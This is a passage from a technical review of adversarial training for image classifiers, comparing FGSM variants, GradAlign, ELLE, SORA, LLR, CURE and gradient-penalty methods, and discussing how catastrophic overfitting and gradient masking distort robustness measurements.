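where A is the set of units that are on for the clean image and B the set that are on for the noisy one. (The full formula weights each unit by the square of its outgoing weight.) Suppose 2% of units are on for the clean image, and all of them stay on when noise brings the total to 50%. The cosine is then 0.02/√(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.2. The clean gradient reflects only a few positions, and FGSM computes its perturbation without any information about the others.

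The experiment shows that one filter can destroy alignment and that collapse doesn't require a deep network, but not that the network would be robust without the filter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find particular filters responsible in deep networks.

### Why adding noise helps

The remedy that takes the least compute is to start the attack from a random point. Wong and colleagues add random noise of up to ε to each pixel value, take a gradient step of 1.25ε from there, and project the result back into the ε-ball. They suggested this works because it exposes the network to more varied perturbations.

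Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that idea by removing variety from PGD training. They moved every PGD perturbation to a corner of the ball, where each pixel value changes by exactly ε. The resulting network was as robust as one from ordinary ten-step training (50.64% against 50.48%), so training doesn't need points from inside the ball. Their own explanation is that noise makes the perturbation shorter. For an image with d pixel values and a step of size α, they prove that the average Euclidean length is at most

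$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

At α = 1.25ε, this length is 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for a full FGSM perturbation. The gap between a smooth loss and its linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so the shorter perturbation reduces the gap by about a fifth.

A shorter FGSM step without noise worked about as well as the noisy version, as expected if the perturbation's length is what matters. With training stopped before any collapse, accuracy under PGD was 36.35% for ordinary FGSM at 8/255, 45.35% for FGSM with a step of 7/255, and 45.60% for the noisy version. On ResNet-18, adding noise raised the largest ε at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

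N-FGSM, a later method that De Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, is hard to reconcile with this account. It adds noise of up to 2ε, takes a step of ε and skips the projection back into the ball. If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, N-FGSM's perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as those of FGSM, yet it avoids collapse in many settings where FGSM fails. Teymourian and colleagues point out this conflict and return to variety as the explanation, this time variety in the size of the perturbations. A network can curve its loss to keep it low at one fixed distance along the attack direction, as in the worked curve above, but it is much harder to do so at many distances at once.

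The two accounts are compatible if either a shorter step or a less predictable one is enough to keep the training attack effective. The corner experiment doesn't contradict the newer account, because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can change direction where the loss bends, before it reaches a corner. Neither kind of noise prevents collapse in every setting. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that N-FGSM collapsed in 200-epoch training runs on CIFAR-10 at 18/255 and above, and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, at 8/255 and above.

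### Penalising the loss of linearity: GradAlign and ELLE

A more direct remedy adds a linearity measure to the training loss. GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, trains on FGSM examples and penalizes one minus the gradient alignment. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, averaged over five runs without early stopping. Robust accuracy is measured under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, at the same ε as in training.

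| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

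Keeping the gradients aligned prevented the collapse, which is the best evidence that loss of linearity helps cause the collapse rather than merely accompanying it. FGSM with GradAlign also avoided collapse at 32/255 and in 200-epoch runs. Accuracy was lower under AutoAttack (44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255), but there was no sign of hidden failure.

The GradAlign penalty adds little when training wouldn't collapse without it. Two-step training at 8/255 was already stable, and GradAlign slightly lowered its robust accuracy. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and adding GradAlign changed robust accuracy from 42.1% to 41.4% at 2/255 and from 30.6% to 30.5% at 4/255. This matches the step-count experiment, in which avoiding a severe loss of linearity made a huge difference but further linearity in a network that hadn't collapsed made almost none.

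Penalties on quantities other than gradient alignment can also prevent collapse. FGSM training with a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient reached 46.69% robust accuracy at 8/255, about a point less than with GradAlign. At 16/255 it was unreliable, averaging 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11 points.

GradAlign's main drawback is that it makes training about three times slower than with FGSM alone, because updating the weights to reduce the penalty requires differentiating a gradient (double backpropagation). ELLE, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, avoids this by penalising the three-point error, which needs only loss values. On their hardware, a CIFAR-10 training run took 5.06 minutes with FGSM, 6.29 minutes with ELLE and 15.89 minutes with GradAlign. ELLE gains part of this speed by using more memory, because it processes three extra points for every training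 image.

ELLE-A is an adaptive version of ELLE that starts with no penalty. When the three-point error on a batch rises more than two standard deviations above its average so far, the penalty jumps to full strength and then decays. ELLE, ELLE-A and GradAlign all had lower AutoAttack accuracy than ten-step PGD training. At 8/255, accuracy was 42.78% for ELLE, 44.32% for ELLE-A and 44.66% for GradAlign, against 46.95% for ten-step training. At 16/255, the three linearity methods were all between 17% and 19%, and ten-step training reached 24.77%.

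ELLE is most useful where other single-step methods break down. After 200 epochs with a WideResNet, N-FGSM had 41.86% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 and ELLE had 39.41%. At 16/255 ELLE led by 18.82% to 13.75%, and at 26/255 by 14.25% to zero. (Random guessing on CIFAR-10 scores 10%, so the last result is a stable network more than a robust one.)

### SORA: measuring the bend to choose the step

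Penalties change the network so that a fixed attack keeps working. SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, instead adjusts the attack's step size based on an estimate of how far along the FGSM direction the loss peaks.

Let g be the input gradient, p its sign and H the Hessian. For a step of size α along p, a quadratic approximation gives

$$\ell(x + \alpha p) \approx \ell(x) + \alpha\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, p^{\top} H p$$

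If the loss bends downward along p, this has a peak at α = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). Computing H would take far too long, so SORA reuses the gradient at the attacked image, g′, as PertAlign does. The change from g to g′ reveals the curvature, and the best step becomes

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p^{\top}g' / \|g\|_1}$$

The fraction in the denominator compares the slope at the end of the attack with the slope at its start. On the worked curve, the slope goes from 4 to −4, so the fraction is −1 and the best step is half the original one, which reaches the curve's peak. If the slope doesn't fall, the loss has no peak ahead, and the method takes the largest step allowed.

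The practical version of SORA makes approximations. It replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, averages the slope ratio over recent batches and uses the result for the next batch. It also starts from a random point and draws each pixel value's step at random between 0 and α*, with a maximum step of 2ε. SORA needs two forward and two backward passes per batch, the same as FGSM training.

On CIFAR-10, SORA's adaptive step size was at its maximum for all but a few early batches, which suggests that the loss stayed close enough to linear for that step. SORA's AutoAttack accuracy on a PreActResNet-18 was 43.83%, about the same as N-FGSM's 43.95%, and its clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher than N-FGSM's. Ten-step PGD training reached 46.15% AutoAttack accuracy.

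The difference is much larger on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which single-step training collapses more easily. SORA kept adjusting its step there and reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 1.90%. Teymourian and colleagues also removed parts of SORA one at a time. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23% without the adaptive step, but only to 45.35% without the random choice of step for each pixel value. On this dataset, matching the step to the curvature matters far more than randomizing it for each pixel value, even though the idea of epsilon overfitting stresses variety.

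The comparison mostly uses the other methods' published settings, which their authors chose for datasets such as CIFAR-10. With tuning, ELLE reached 44.21% accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD, close to SORA, but took about twice as long to train and used three times the memory. GradAlign still did poorly after tuning, with a best result of 8.65% over five penalty strengths. Tuned N-FGSM reached 37.08%, but the same settings lowered its CIFAR-10 result from 48.73% to 39.84%. SORA's main advantage is that one set of settings worked on every dataset tested.

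### When PGD is misled too

So far PGD has served as the reliable attack that exposes FGSM. It can fail for the same reason as FGSM, only less often. Several results from Teymourian and colleagues show a much larger gap between PGD and AutoAttack than the usual few points:

| Training method and data | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50.99% | 46.46% |
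| NuAT, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 35.53% | 18.60% |
| NuAT, WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 29.37% | 7.13% |
| N-FGSM, PathMNIST | 18.84% | 1.90% |

NuAT is a single-step method that penalises changes in the network's outputs between clean and attacked images. A WideResNet trained with NuAT kept 56.08% accuracy under FGSM, and each stronger attack removed about half or more of the remaining accuracy. Testing only up to ten-step PGD would have overestimated the network's robustness fourfold.

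The training recipe can matter as much as the method. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty fast training methods under shared settings, with 100 epochs and three runs each. On CIFAR-10, NuAT with a ResNet-18 had 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 50.49% of multi-step PGD training with averaged weights. Teymourian and colleagues measured only 18.60% for NuAT on the same architecture, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. Pan and Yao averaged the weights over training, softened the training labels and kept the best checkpoint of each run, and any of these choices could account for the difference.

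Pan and Yao's results for ELLE show how masking can go undetected in a careful evaluation. Over three runs, ELLE averaged 50.74% under ten-step PGD, 47.19% under 50-step PGD and 32.46% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack average and its standard deviation of 25.27 points are consistent with two successful runs near 47% and one failed run near 3%. If so, the failed run would still have scored about 47% under ten-step PGD and 37% under 50-step PGD. Pan and Yao chose each run's final network by its accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so the failed network would have looked almost normal. Penalising the three-point error had not prevented masking, perhaps because the measure uses random points instead of the worst ones.

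Choosing the best checkpoint can also hide a collapse completely. Plain FGSM training has an AutoAttack accuracy of 37.28% in the benchmark, probably because the chosen checkpoint came from before the collapse. The figure is accurate for that network but is weak evidence of whether the training method is stable.

In the same benchmark, GradAlign, which explicitly penalizes nonlinearity, reached 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack after 5,612 seconds of training, while N-FGSM reached 47.77% after 1,941 seconds. The difference in accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs. Several other single-step methods scored about two percentage points higher than both. One of them, FGSM-PGI, starts each attack from gradients accumulated earlier in training and has no explicit linearity penalty.

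Masking can reverse the ranking of two networks even when neither has collapsed. Qin and colleagues compared a network from ten-step adversarial training with one trained to keep γ small. The adversarially trained network had higher accuracy under a common 20-step attack (56.76% against 54.24%) but lower accuracy under their strongest attack (48.79% against 51.13%). They suggest that ordinary adversarial training may leave some masking. Part of the drop may instead occur because the strongest attack also tries every wrong class separately.

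### Whether high linearity is necessary

If the loss is exactly linear across the ball, FGSM is the best attack, so accuracy under PGD can't collapse while accuracy under FGSM stays high. High linearity is therefore enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting. It isn't enough for robustness, since a constant classifier is perfectly linear but useless. Training with a penalty on nonlinearity may also fail to make the loss linear, or may make it linear only at the points sampled for the penalty.

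Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, asked whether high linearity is also necessary. They trained a small network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, using FGSM at 16/255. They compared FGSM alone, with GradAlign, with a penalty that pushes the weight matrices towards orthogonality, and with both penalties. They measured robustness as accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 test images.

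With GradAlign, alignment stayed high and robustness never declined. Without GradAlign, alignment fell considerably while robustness was still rising. In the plain version, robustness later fell, roughly between epochs 20 and 60, then recovered while alignment remained almost zero. The version with the orthogonality penalty also lost and regained robustness, and the penalty did not stop alignment from falling. Sivashankar and Selvam conclude that high linearity is probably sufficient to avoid catastrophic overfitting but not necessary.

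They are right in principle that robustness doesn't require linearity. The loss in the third section that bends downward within the ball is nonlinear but harmless. Their experiment is much weaker evidence that trained networks are robust without being linear. The two-page paper presents its results as training curves for one small architecture, which they chose because they lacked the computing power for a ResNet-18. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's larger network, alignment and robustness fell together.

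A more serious problem is that ten-step PGD is least reliable when gradients at nearby points are almost unrelated, so the apparent recovery could itself be gradient masking. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy for NuAT shows how large that error can be. Near-zero alignment could also be harmless, because the cosine can be low when the loss is almost flat. In the recovered networks, a much lower accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD would indicate masking, and a small γ would indicate an almost flat loss.

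## Whether training for linearity or small gradients raises robust accuracy

Measurements on finished networks can show that linearity and robustness occur together, but not whether linearity causes robustness. Changing how networks are trained tests this more directly. By the bound in the third section, the loss under attack is at most the sum of the clean loss, the slope term and the linearity error γ. If these quantities control robustness, a training method that lowers one of them should raise robust accuracy.

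Researchers have trained networks with penalties on γ, on curvature and on the size of the input gradient. The results need careful interpretation because no penalty changes only one of these quantities. As the third section showed, a cross-entropy loss that is nearly linear and low at the clean image can't be steep. A penalty on linearity error therefore tends to reduce the slope too, and a penalty on the slope turns out to reduce curvature.

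### The local linearity regularizer

Qin and colleagues turned the bound into a training objective in 2019. Their local linearity regularizer (LLR) minimises, for each training image,

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\,\left|\delta_{\text{LLR}}^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\right|$$

where δ_LLR is the perturbation at which the straight-line prediction is furthest off, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties.

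Each weight update starts from a random perturbation in the ball. A few PGD steps move it towards the point where the gap between the loss and its linear prediction is largest. The procedure then computes the gap at the resulting point and the change in loss that the gradient predicts. It adds both to the clean loss and updates the weights to lower the total. The perturbed image affects training only through the gap. Because the objective contains the input gradient, the update needs second derivatives, which is why the networks use softplus instead of ReLU.

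The bound gives equal weight to the clean loss, γ and the slope penalty, but a hyperparameter search led to training weights of 2, 4 and 3, respectively, on CIFAR-10 and 3, 3 and 6 on ImageNet at 4/255. The radius also grows from zero over the first 15 or 20 epochs, so that the penalty increases gradually.

The table shows results for four WideResNet-40-8 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all using softplus. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. The strongest attack, from the step-count experiment, targets every wrong class in turn.

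| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Strongest attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% | 8.15 |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% | 2.50 |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% | 3.90 |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% | 3.63 |

LLR was three points more accurate than adversarial training under the strongest attack. Switching the activation from ReLU to softplus improved adversarial training by almost as much, adding 2.9 points to the 46.89% it reached with ReLU. A published TRADES network with a somewhat different architecture scored 52.58% under the same attack, so LLR roughly matched the best CIFAR-10 result of the time.

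On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR had 47.0% robust accuracy and 72.7% clean accuracy, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training. LLR used two search steps per update instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The evaluation covered only 1,000 images, but the LLR model classified 73 more of them correctly under attack, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

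At 16/255, LLR lost its advantage. It scored 6.1% and adversarial training 6.3%, a difference of two images, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues suspect that the radius is too large, since attacks of that size add visible parts of other objects to the image. The bound suggests that linearity is also harder to maintain at this radius, because for a smooth loss, γ grows about sixteenfold when the radius quadruples, and the network has to give up much more to keep its loss nearly linear.

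These results are from 2019 and far below current records, but they remain useful because the same group trained most of the competing networks and attacked them all the same way.

### How much of the gain came from γ

LLR penalises both linearity error and slope, so its success doesn't show which matters. Qin and colleagues also trained networks without the slope penalty. The CIFAR-10 networks in this experiment are slightly smaller than those above.

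| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.79% | 39.7% |
| Penalty on γ only | 49.38% | 41.3% |
| Penalties on γ and slope | 51.13% | 47.0% |

Penalizing γ alone gave about the same robust accuracy as adversarial training. This is a strong result, since ordinary training gives zero, and it supports the argument in the third section that a small γ and a small clean loss are together enough for robustness. But the name "local linearity regularizer" overstates the role of linearity, because most of LLR's lead over adversarial training in this comparison came from the slope penalty (1.75 of 2.34 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 of 7.3 on ImageNet).

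Another of their networks suggests that networks with similar γ can differ by several points in robust accuracy. It was trained on γ alone with two search steps, and its values of γ on CIFAR-10 test images were similar to those of a network trained on 20-step PGD. Its accuracy under the strongest attack was 44.5%, compared with 48.79% for the adversarially trained network in the table. These are separate training runs, so the comparison is loose.

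### Linearity shows how far to trust a weak test

The more linear the loss is near an input, the closer a single gradient step comes to the worst perturbation, so a strong attack should have less advantage over a weak one.

Qin and colleagues tested this by gradually strengthening the attack on the two CIFAR-10 networks whose ranking reversed in the previous section. Accuracy fell from 53.32% to 51.14% (2.18 points) for the network trained with LLR and from 54.43% to 48.79% (5.64 points) for the one trained with adversarial training.

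The table of four methods shows that this effect is distinct from robustness. Between the 20-step attack and the strongest one, CURE, which penalises curvature, lost 3.90 points and LLR lost 3.63, but CURE's final accuracy was 7.3 points lower. A small fall means that the weaker attack gave a nearly correct estimate of robust accuracy, whether that accuracy was high or low. TRADES had the smallest fall without any explicit linearity penalty. Qin and colleagues didn't report γ for that network, so its loss may be just as linear for other reasons.

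Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already noticed a similar paradox. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM at 4/255 and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After further training on adversarial examples, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%. The network was then far more robust, but "easier to fool" in the sense that a simple attack worked nearly as well as a complex one.

### Penalising curvature alone

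CURE comes closer than LLR to testing linearity alone, because its penalty on changes in the input gradient is zero for any loss that is linear in the input, however steep. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned normally trained networks with this penalty for 20 epochs, computing the classification loss only on clean images.

| Network and accuracy | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
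|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The robust figures are for 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On SVHN at 12/255, CURE scored 28.4% and adversarial training 33%. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain CURE's success. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that estimates its direction from loss values alone was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5%.

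Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature is a driving effect of adversarial training, not a by-product. Their curvature penalty raised robust accuracy from zero to about 40%, which shows that penalizing curvature can make a network robust, but doesn't rule out that a smaller gradient also contributed. They found that curvature fell during training as robust accuracy rose, but they did not report the size of the gradient. It probably fell too, since a low, nearly straight cross-entropy loss can't be steep.

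They also compared the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which give the curvature in each direction, for a CURE network and one that they had trained further on adversarial examples. The two sets were very similar. This doesn't prove that networks with equal curvature can differ in robustness, because the 43.7% in the table belongs to a different network, which Mądry and colleagues had trained from scratch. The paper suggests that CURE may have scored lower because adversarial training has effects that second derivatives don't capture, or because CURE's settings weren't the best ones.

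### Penalising the slope alone

The opposite experiment leaves linearity out of the objective. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained networks on clean images with the loss

$$0.8\,\ell(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1$$

Preprocessing divides the pixel values by σ = 0.225 before they reach the network, and the σ in the formula undoes this scaling. The penalty is therefore the slope term of the bound, with a weight of 1.2. Training does not search for a perturbation.

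They applied this to Swin-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet, and compared it with adversarial training that used three PGD steps at 4/255. Both started from the same kind of pretrained network. The robust accuracy figures are for AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
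| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255 and took 63% of the computing time per batch. Raising its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 brought robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The difference between the two methods grows from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. This would be expected if the gradient penalty controls the slope but not the linearity error γ, because the slope term grows in proportion to ε and γ grows roughly as ε². The results at the smaller radii may understate the difference, though, because adversarial training at 1/255 might do better at that radius than adversarial training at 4/255.

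Training with a gradient penalty may cause gradient masking, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had warned that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked the penalized network for masking in several ways. Doubling the steps of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks broke only another 0.02% of images, and adding further attacks broke 0.08%. Adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network were weaker than direct attacks, leaving 63.59% accuracy compared with 54% under 100-step PGD. If masking had protected the network, the transferred examples should have been stronger than the direct attacks.

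The gradient penalty, which gives the network no fixed attack to overfit, also avoided catastrophic overfitting. When the same transformer was trained with random-start FGSM, its robust accuracy collapsed after epoch 43. At epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a PreActResNet-18 trained with the gradient penalty had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for three-step adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was much higher, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%. The adversarial training baseline is modest. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports 46.74% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, a similar network, trained with ten-step PGD.

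### Why ReLU networks fail to learn small gradients

Earlier studies of gradient penalties reported weak or inconclusive results on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to the activation function. They replaced the ReLU units in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape, and briefly retrained the network to recover its accuracy. They then trained each version for 50 epochs on ImageNet.

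| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by one point with adversarial training and by 23 points with the gradient penalty. The penalty benefits more because shrinking the input gradient requires differentiating it with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network, the input gradient of the logits jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Differentiation does not account for these jumps, so the weight updates are based on a misleading estimate of how the penalty will change.

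The ReLU network's clean accuracy also collapsed, which means it never learned the task under the penalty. The experiment therefore shows when a network can be trained with a slope penalty, but gives little evidence about whether a small slope is enough for robustness. Even smooth networks failed with a non-adaptive optimiser or with too high a learning rate at the start, when the gradient's size changes very quickly.

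Reducing an activation's curvature can lower robust accuracy. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained CIFAR networks with adjustable versions of softplus and SiLU, using three adversarial training methods, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell below and above that range. The largest second derivative is 0.25 for standard softplus and 0.5 for standard SiLU, both well below the range. Each setting had only one training run, but the pattern recurred across two architectures and two datasets.

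This doesn't contradict the case for a locally linear loss, because the curvature of an activation doesn't determine the curvature of the network. In a plain network, making softplus ten times more curved has the same effect as multiplying the weights before it by ten and dividing those after it by ten. Training can undo the change if that lowers the loss. Yu and colleagues explain their result by the sharpness of the loss as the weights vary, and they measured the Hessian with respect to weights, not pixels. Their finding is about how well a network trains and generalises, so we can't tell from it how linear the loss is around an image.

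### Equal slopes, different losses at the edge

The measurements Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made on their three transformers are the best evidence for separating slope from linearity error. The table averages these measurements over ImageNet validation images, but they vary greatly from image to image, especially for the ordinary network.

| | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
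|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | about 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Curvature divided by gradient length | about 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Three-point error | 0.00355 | 0.0000186 | 0.0000082 |
| AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 | 0.00% | 51.58% | 56.12% |

Both robust networks have gradients about a hundred times shorter than the ordinary network's, and their three-point errors are hundreds of times smaller on average. The three-point error is squared, so the gap it measures shrank by a factor of roughly 14 to 21. The gradient penalty reduced this error without including any term for linearity, so its robustness isn't evidence that small gradients alone make a network robust.

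The two robust networks have almost the same slope and curvature at the clean image, but their robust accuracies differ by 4.5 points. To find out why, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the loss along the path from clean images to the result of a five-step PGD attack. Close to the clean image, the adversarially trained network had the higher loss. Further out, the gradient-penalty network had the higher loss, as its slope and curvature grew much faster. They suggest that the gradient-penalty network overfits to clean images by learning to be flat exactly where training applies the penalty.

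For these two networks, then, the missing robustness comes from the loss bending upwards between the clean image and the edge of the ball. The gradient and curvature at the clean image do not capture this bending. The three-point error, which uses points throughout the ball, is more than twice as large for the weaker network, so it ranks the pair correctly.

If this account is right, applying the penalty away from the clean image should help. When random noise of about 4/255 was added to each image and training ran for ten more epochs, robust accuracy rose only from 51.66% to 52.04%. It reached 56.49% with the penalty applied to PGD examples, but that run started from the adversarially trained network and added only one epoch, so the penalty accounts for at most the last 0.4 points.

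### Where gradient size orders models correctly

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured the L1 norm of the gradient for three published adversarially trained networks on 10,000 ImageNet images. The last two columns split the images by whether the network still classified them correctly under ten-step PGD.

| Network | AutoAttack accuracy | Average L1 norm | Norm where the attack fails | Norm where it succeeds |
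|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.96% | 56.82 | 11.78 | 86.82 |
| Swin-B | 56.16% | 37.42 | 10.96 | 75.90 |
| Swin-L | 59.56% | 33.73 | 7.08 | 75.64 |

Across the three networks, a smaller gradient norm goes with higher robust accuracy. But clean accuracy (63.99%, 76.86% and 78.53%) gives the same order, so the gradient norm adds no information about ranking here. The norm also gives the wrong order in the closer comparison above, where the adversarially trained Swin-B is more robust than the one with the gradient penalty despite having a slightly larger average L1 norm. Among ordinary networks, the norm ranges from 2,408 to 3,892, but robust accuracy is zero for all of them.

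Within each network, gradients are much smaller on images where the attack fails than on images where it succeeds. Part of this difference is expected, because in each case the network misclassifies more than half of the successfully attacked images even without the attack. The cross-entropy gradient is usually large on such images because the correct class has a low probability.

The distributions of gradient size also differ, which an average doesn't show. The adversarially trained Swin-B has large gradients on nearly all the images it misclassifies, whereas the model trained with the gradient penalty has small gradients on many misclassified images. Small gradients on those images don't raise robust accuracy, so part of the penalty's effect is wasted.

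The direction of the gradient can matter as well as its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin transformer to align the gradients of its class logits with the edges in the image, without penalizing the gradients' size. The network kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. This surprising result is hard to interpret because their measurements of slope and curvature cover the other robust networks but not this one. The edge penalty may have worked by making the gradients smaller or the loss more linear. Two variants of the penalty, one using the loss gradient and the other using the absolute values of the logit gradients, produced no robustness.

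### Newer methods that argue from linearity

Researchers often cite local linearity to justify recent training methods. Teymourian and colleagues measure it during training to set SORA's step size, while others cite it without measuring it during training.

Wang and Liu's Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT) adds a linearity penalty to adversarial training. For each image, it uses PGD to find an adversarial example and computes the logits at the clean image, the adversarial example and the midpoint between them. It penalises the difference between the change in logits from the clean image to the midpoint and the change from the midpoint to the adversarial example. Up to a constant factor, this penalty is the three-point error, but it uses logits instead of the loss, fixes the third point at the midpoint, and takes the line to the adversarial example instead of a random segment.

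The effect on accuracy under AutoAttack was small. These are averages of three runs with a ResNet-18 at 8/255:

| Base method | CIFAR-10, without and with | CIFAR-100, without and with | Tiny-ImageNet, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.74%, 48.00% | 25.02%, 24.88% | 17.07%, 17.77% |
| TRADES | 47.62%, 47.47% | 24.51%, 25.05% | 16.60%, 16.92% |
| MART | 46.70%, 47.03% | 25.00%, 25.34% | 17.18%, 17.79% |
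| Consistency-AT | 47.72%, 48.98% | 25.39%, 26.31% | 17.60%, 18.84% |

MART and Consistency-AT are two more variants of adversarial training. The penalty raised robust accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons, by at most 1.26 points, and usually raised clean accuracy too. However, Wang and Liu do not report a network's linearity error before and after adding the penalty. The link to linearity rests on a theorem that if the logits change in exact proportion to the perturbation at every point of the path, their second-order change along it is zero. Training checks only the midpoint, so an S-shaped curve that crosses the straight line there passes the check perfectly even though it bends on both sides.

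Wang and Liu base the penalty on an observation about how logits change under attack. In a network with PGD training, the logits changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. For ordinary networks the reverse was true. They infer that the remaining failures come from decision boundaries that lie too close to the image, and that making the outputs change even less won't help. This agrees with the linear classifier in the first section, whose robustness depended on the margin as well as the slope.

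The finding is compatible with the much larger gradients that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found on images where attacks succeed, because they measured gradients of the loss. Cross-entropy multiplies the gradients of the logits by factors that approach zero as the network becomes confident, so an image with a wide margin can have a small loss gradient even when its logit gradients are large.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) uses linearity to choose which input directions to penalise. At any given input, a ReLU layer has the same effect as multiplication by a simple matrix built from one vector. The method gets this vector from the ordinary forward pass. Combining these vectors with the weights gives one direction in the input space for each hidden layer, along which the network is expected to be most sensitive. Training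 penalises the network's response in these directions, so it mainly penalises slope, and it needs no input gradients.

On MNIST, removing these directions from adversarial perturbations cut their success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. Training with the penalty matched 40-step PGD training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean length. It matched three-step PGD training up to 2%, with less computation. Beyond those sizes, PGD training was better. Johnson and Rim attribute this to larger perturbations leaving the region where their linear description holds. They infer that limit from the accuracies rather than measuring it, but the pattern matches that of the gradient penalty on ImageNet, where controlling the slope at the clean image was nearly enough for small perturbations but not for larger ones.

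## Whether the measures rank different models correctly

If a smaller input gradient or a better linearity score reliably indicated a more robust network, developers could compare networks without running attacks that take a lot of compute. In the previous section, the input gradient norm ranked three ImageNet networks correctly, but a random score would do so one time in six. A fair test needs many networks and a count of how often the score ranks them in the same order as robust accuracy does.

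### Comparing networks in pairs

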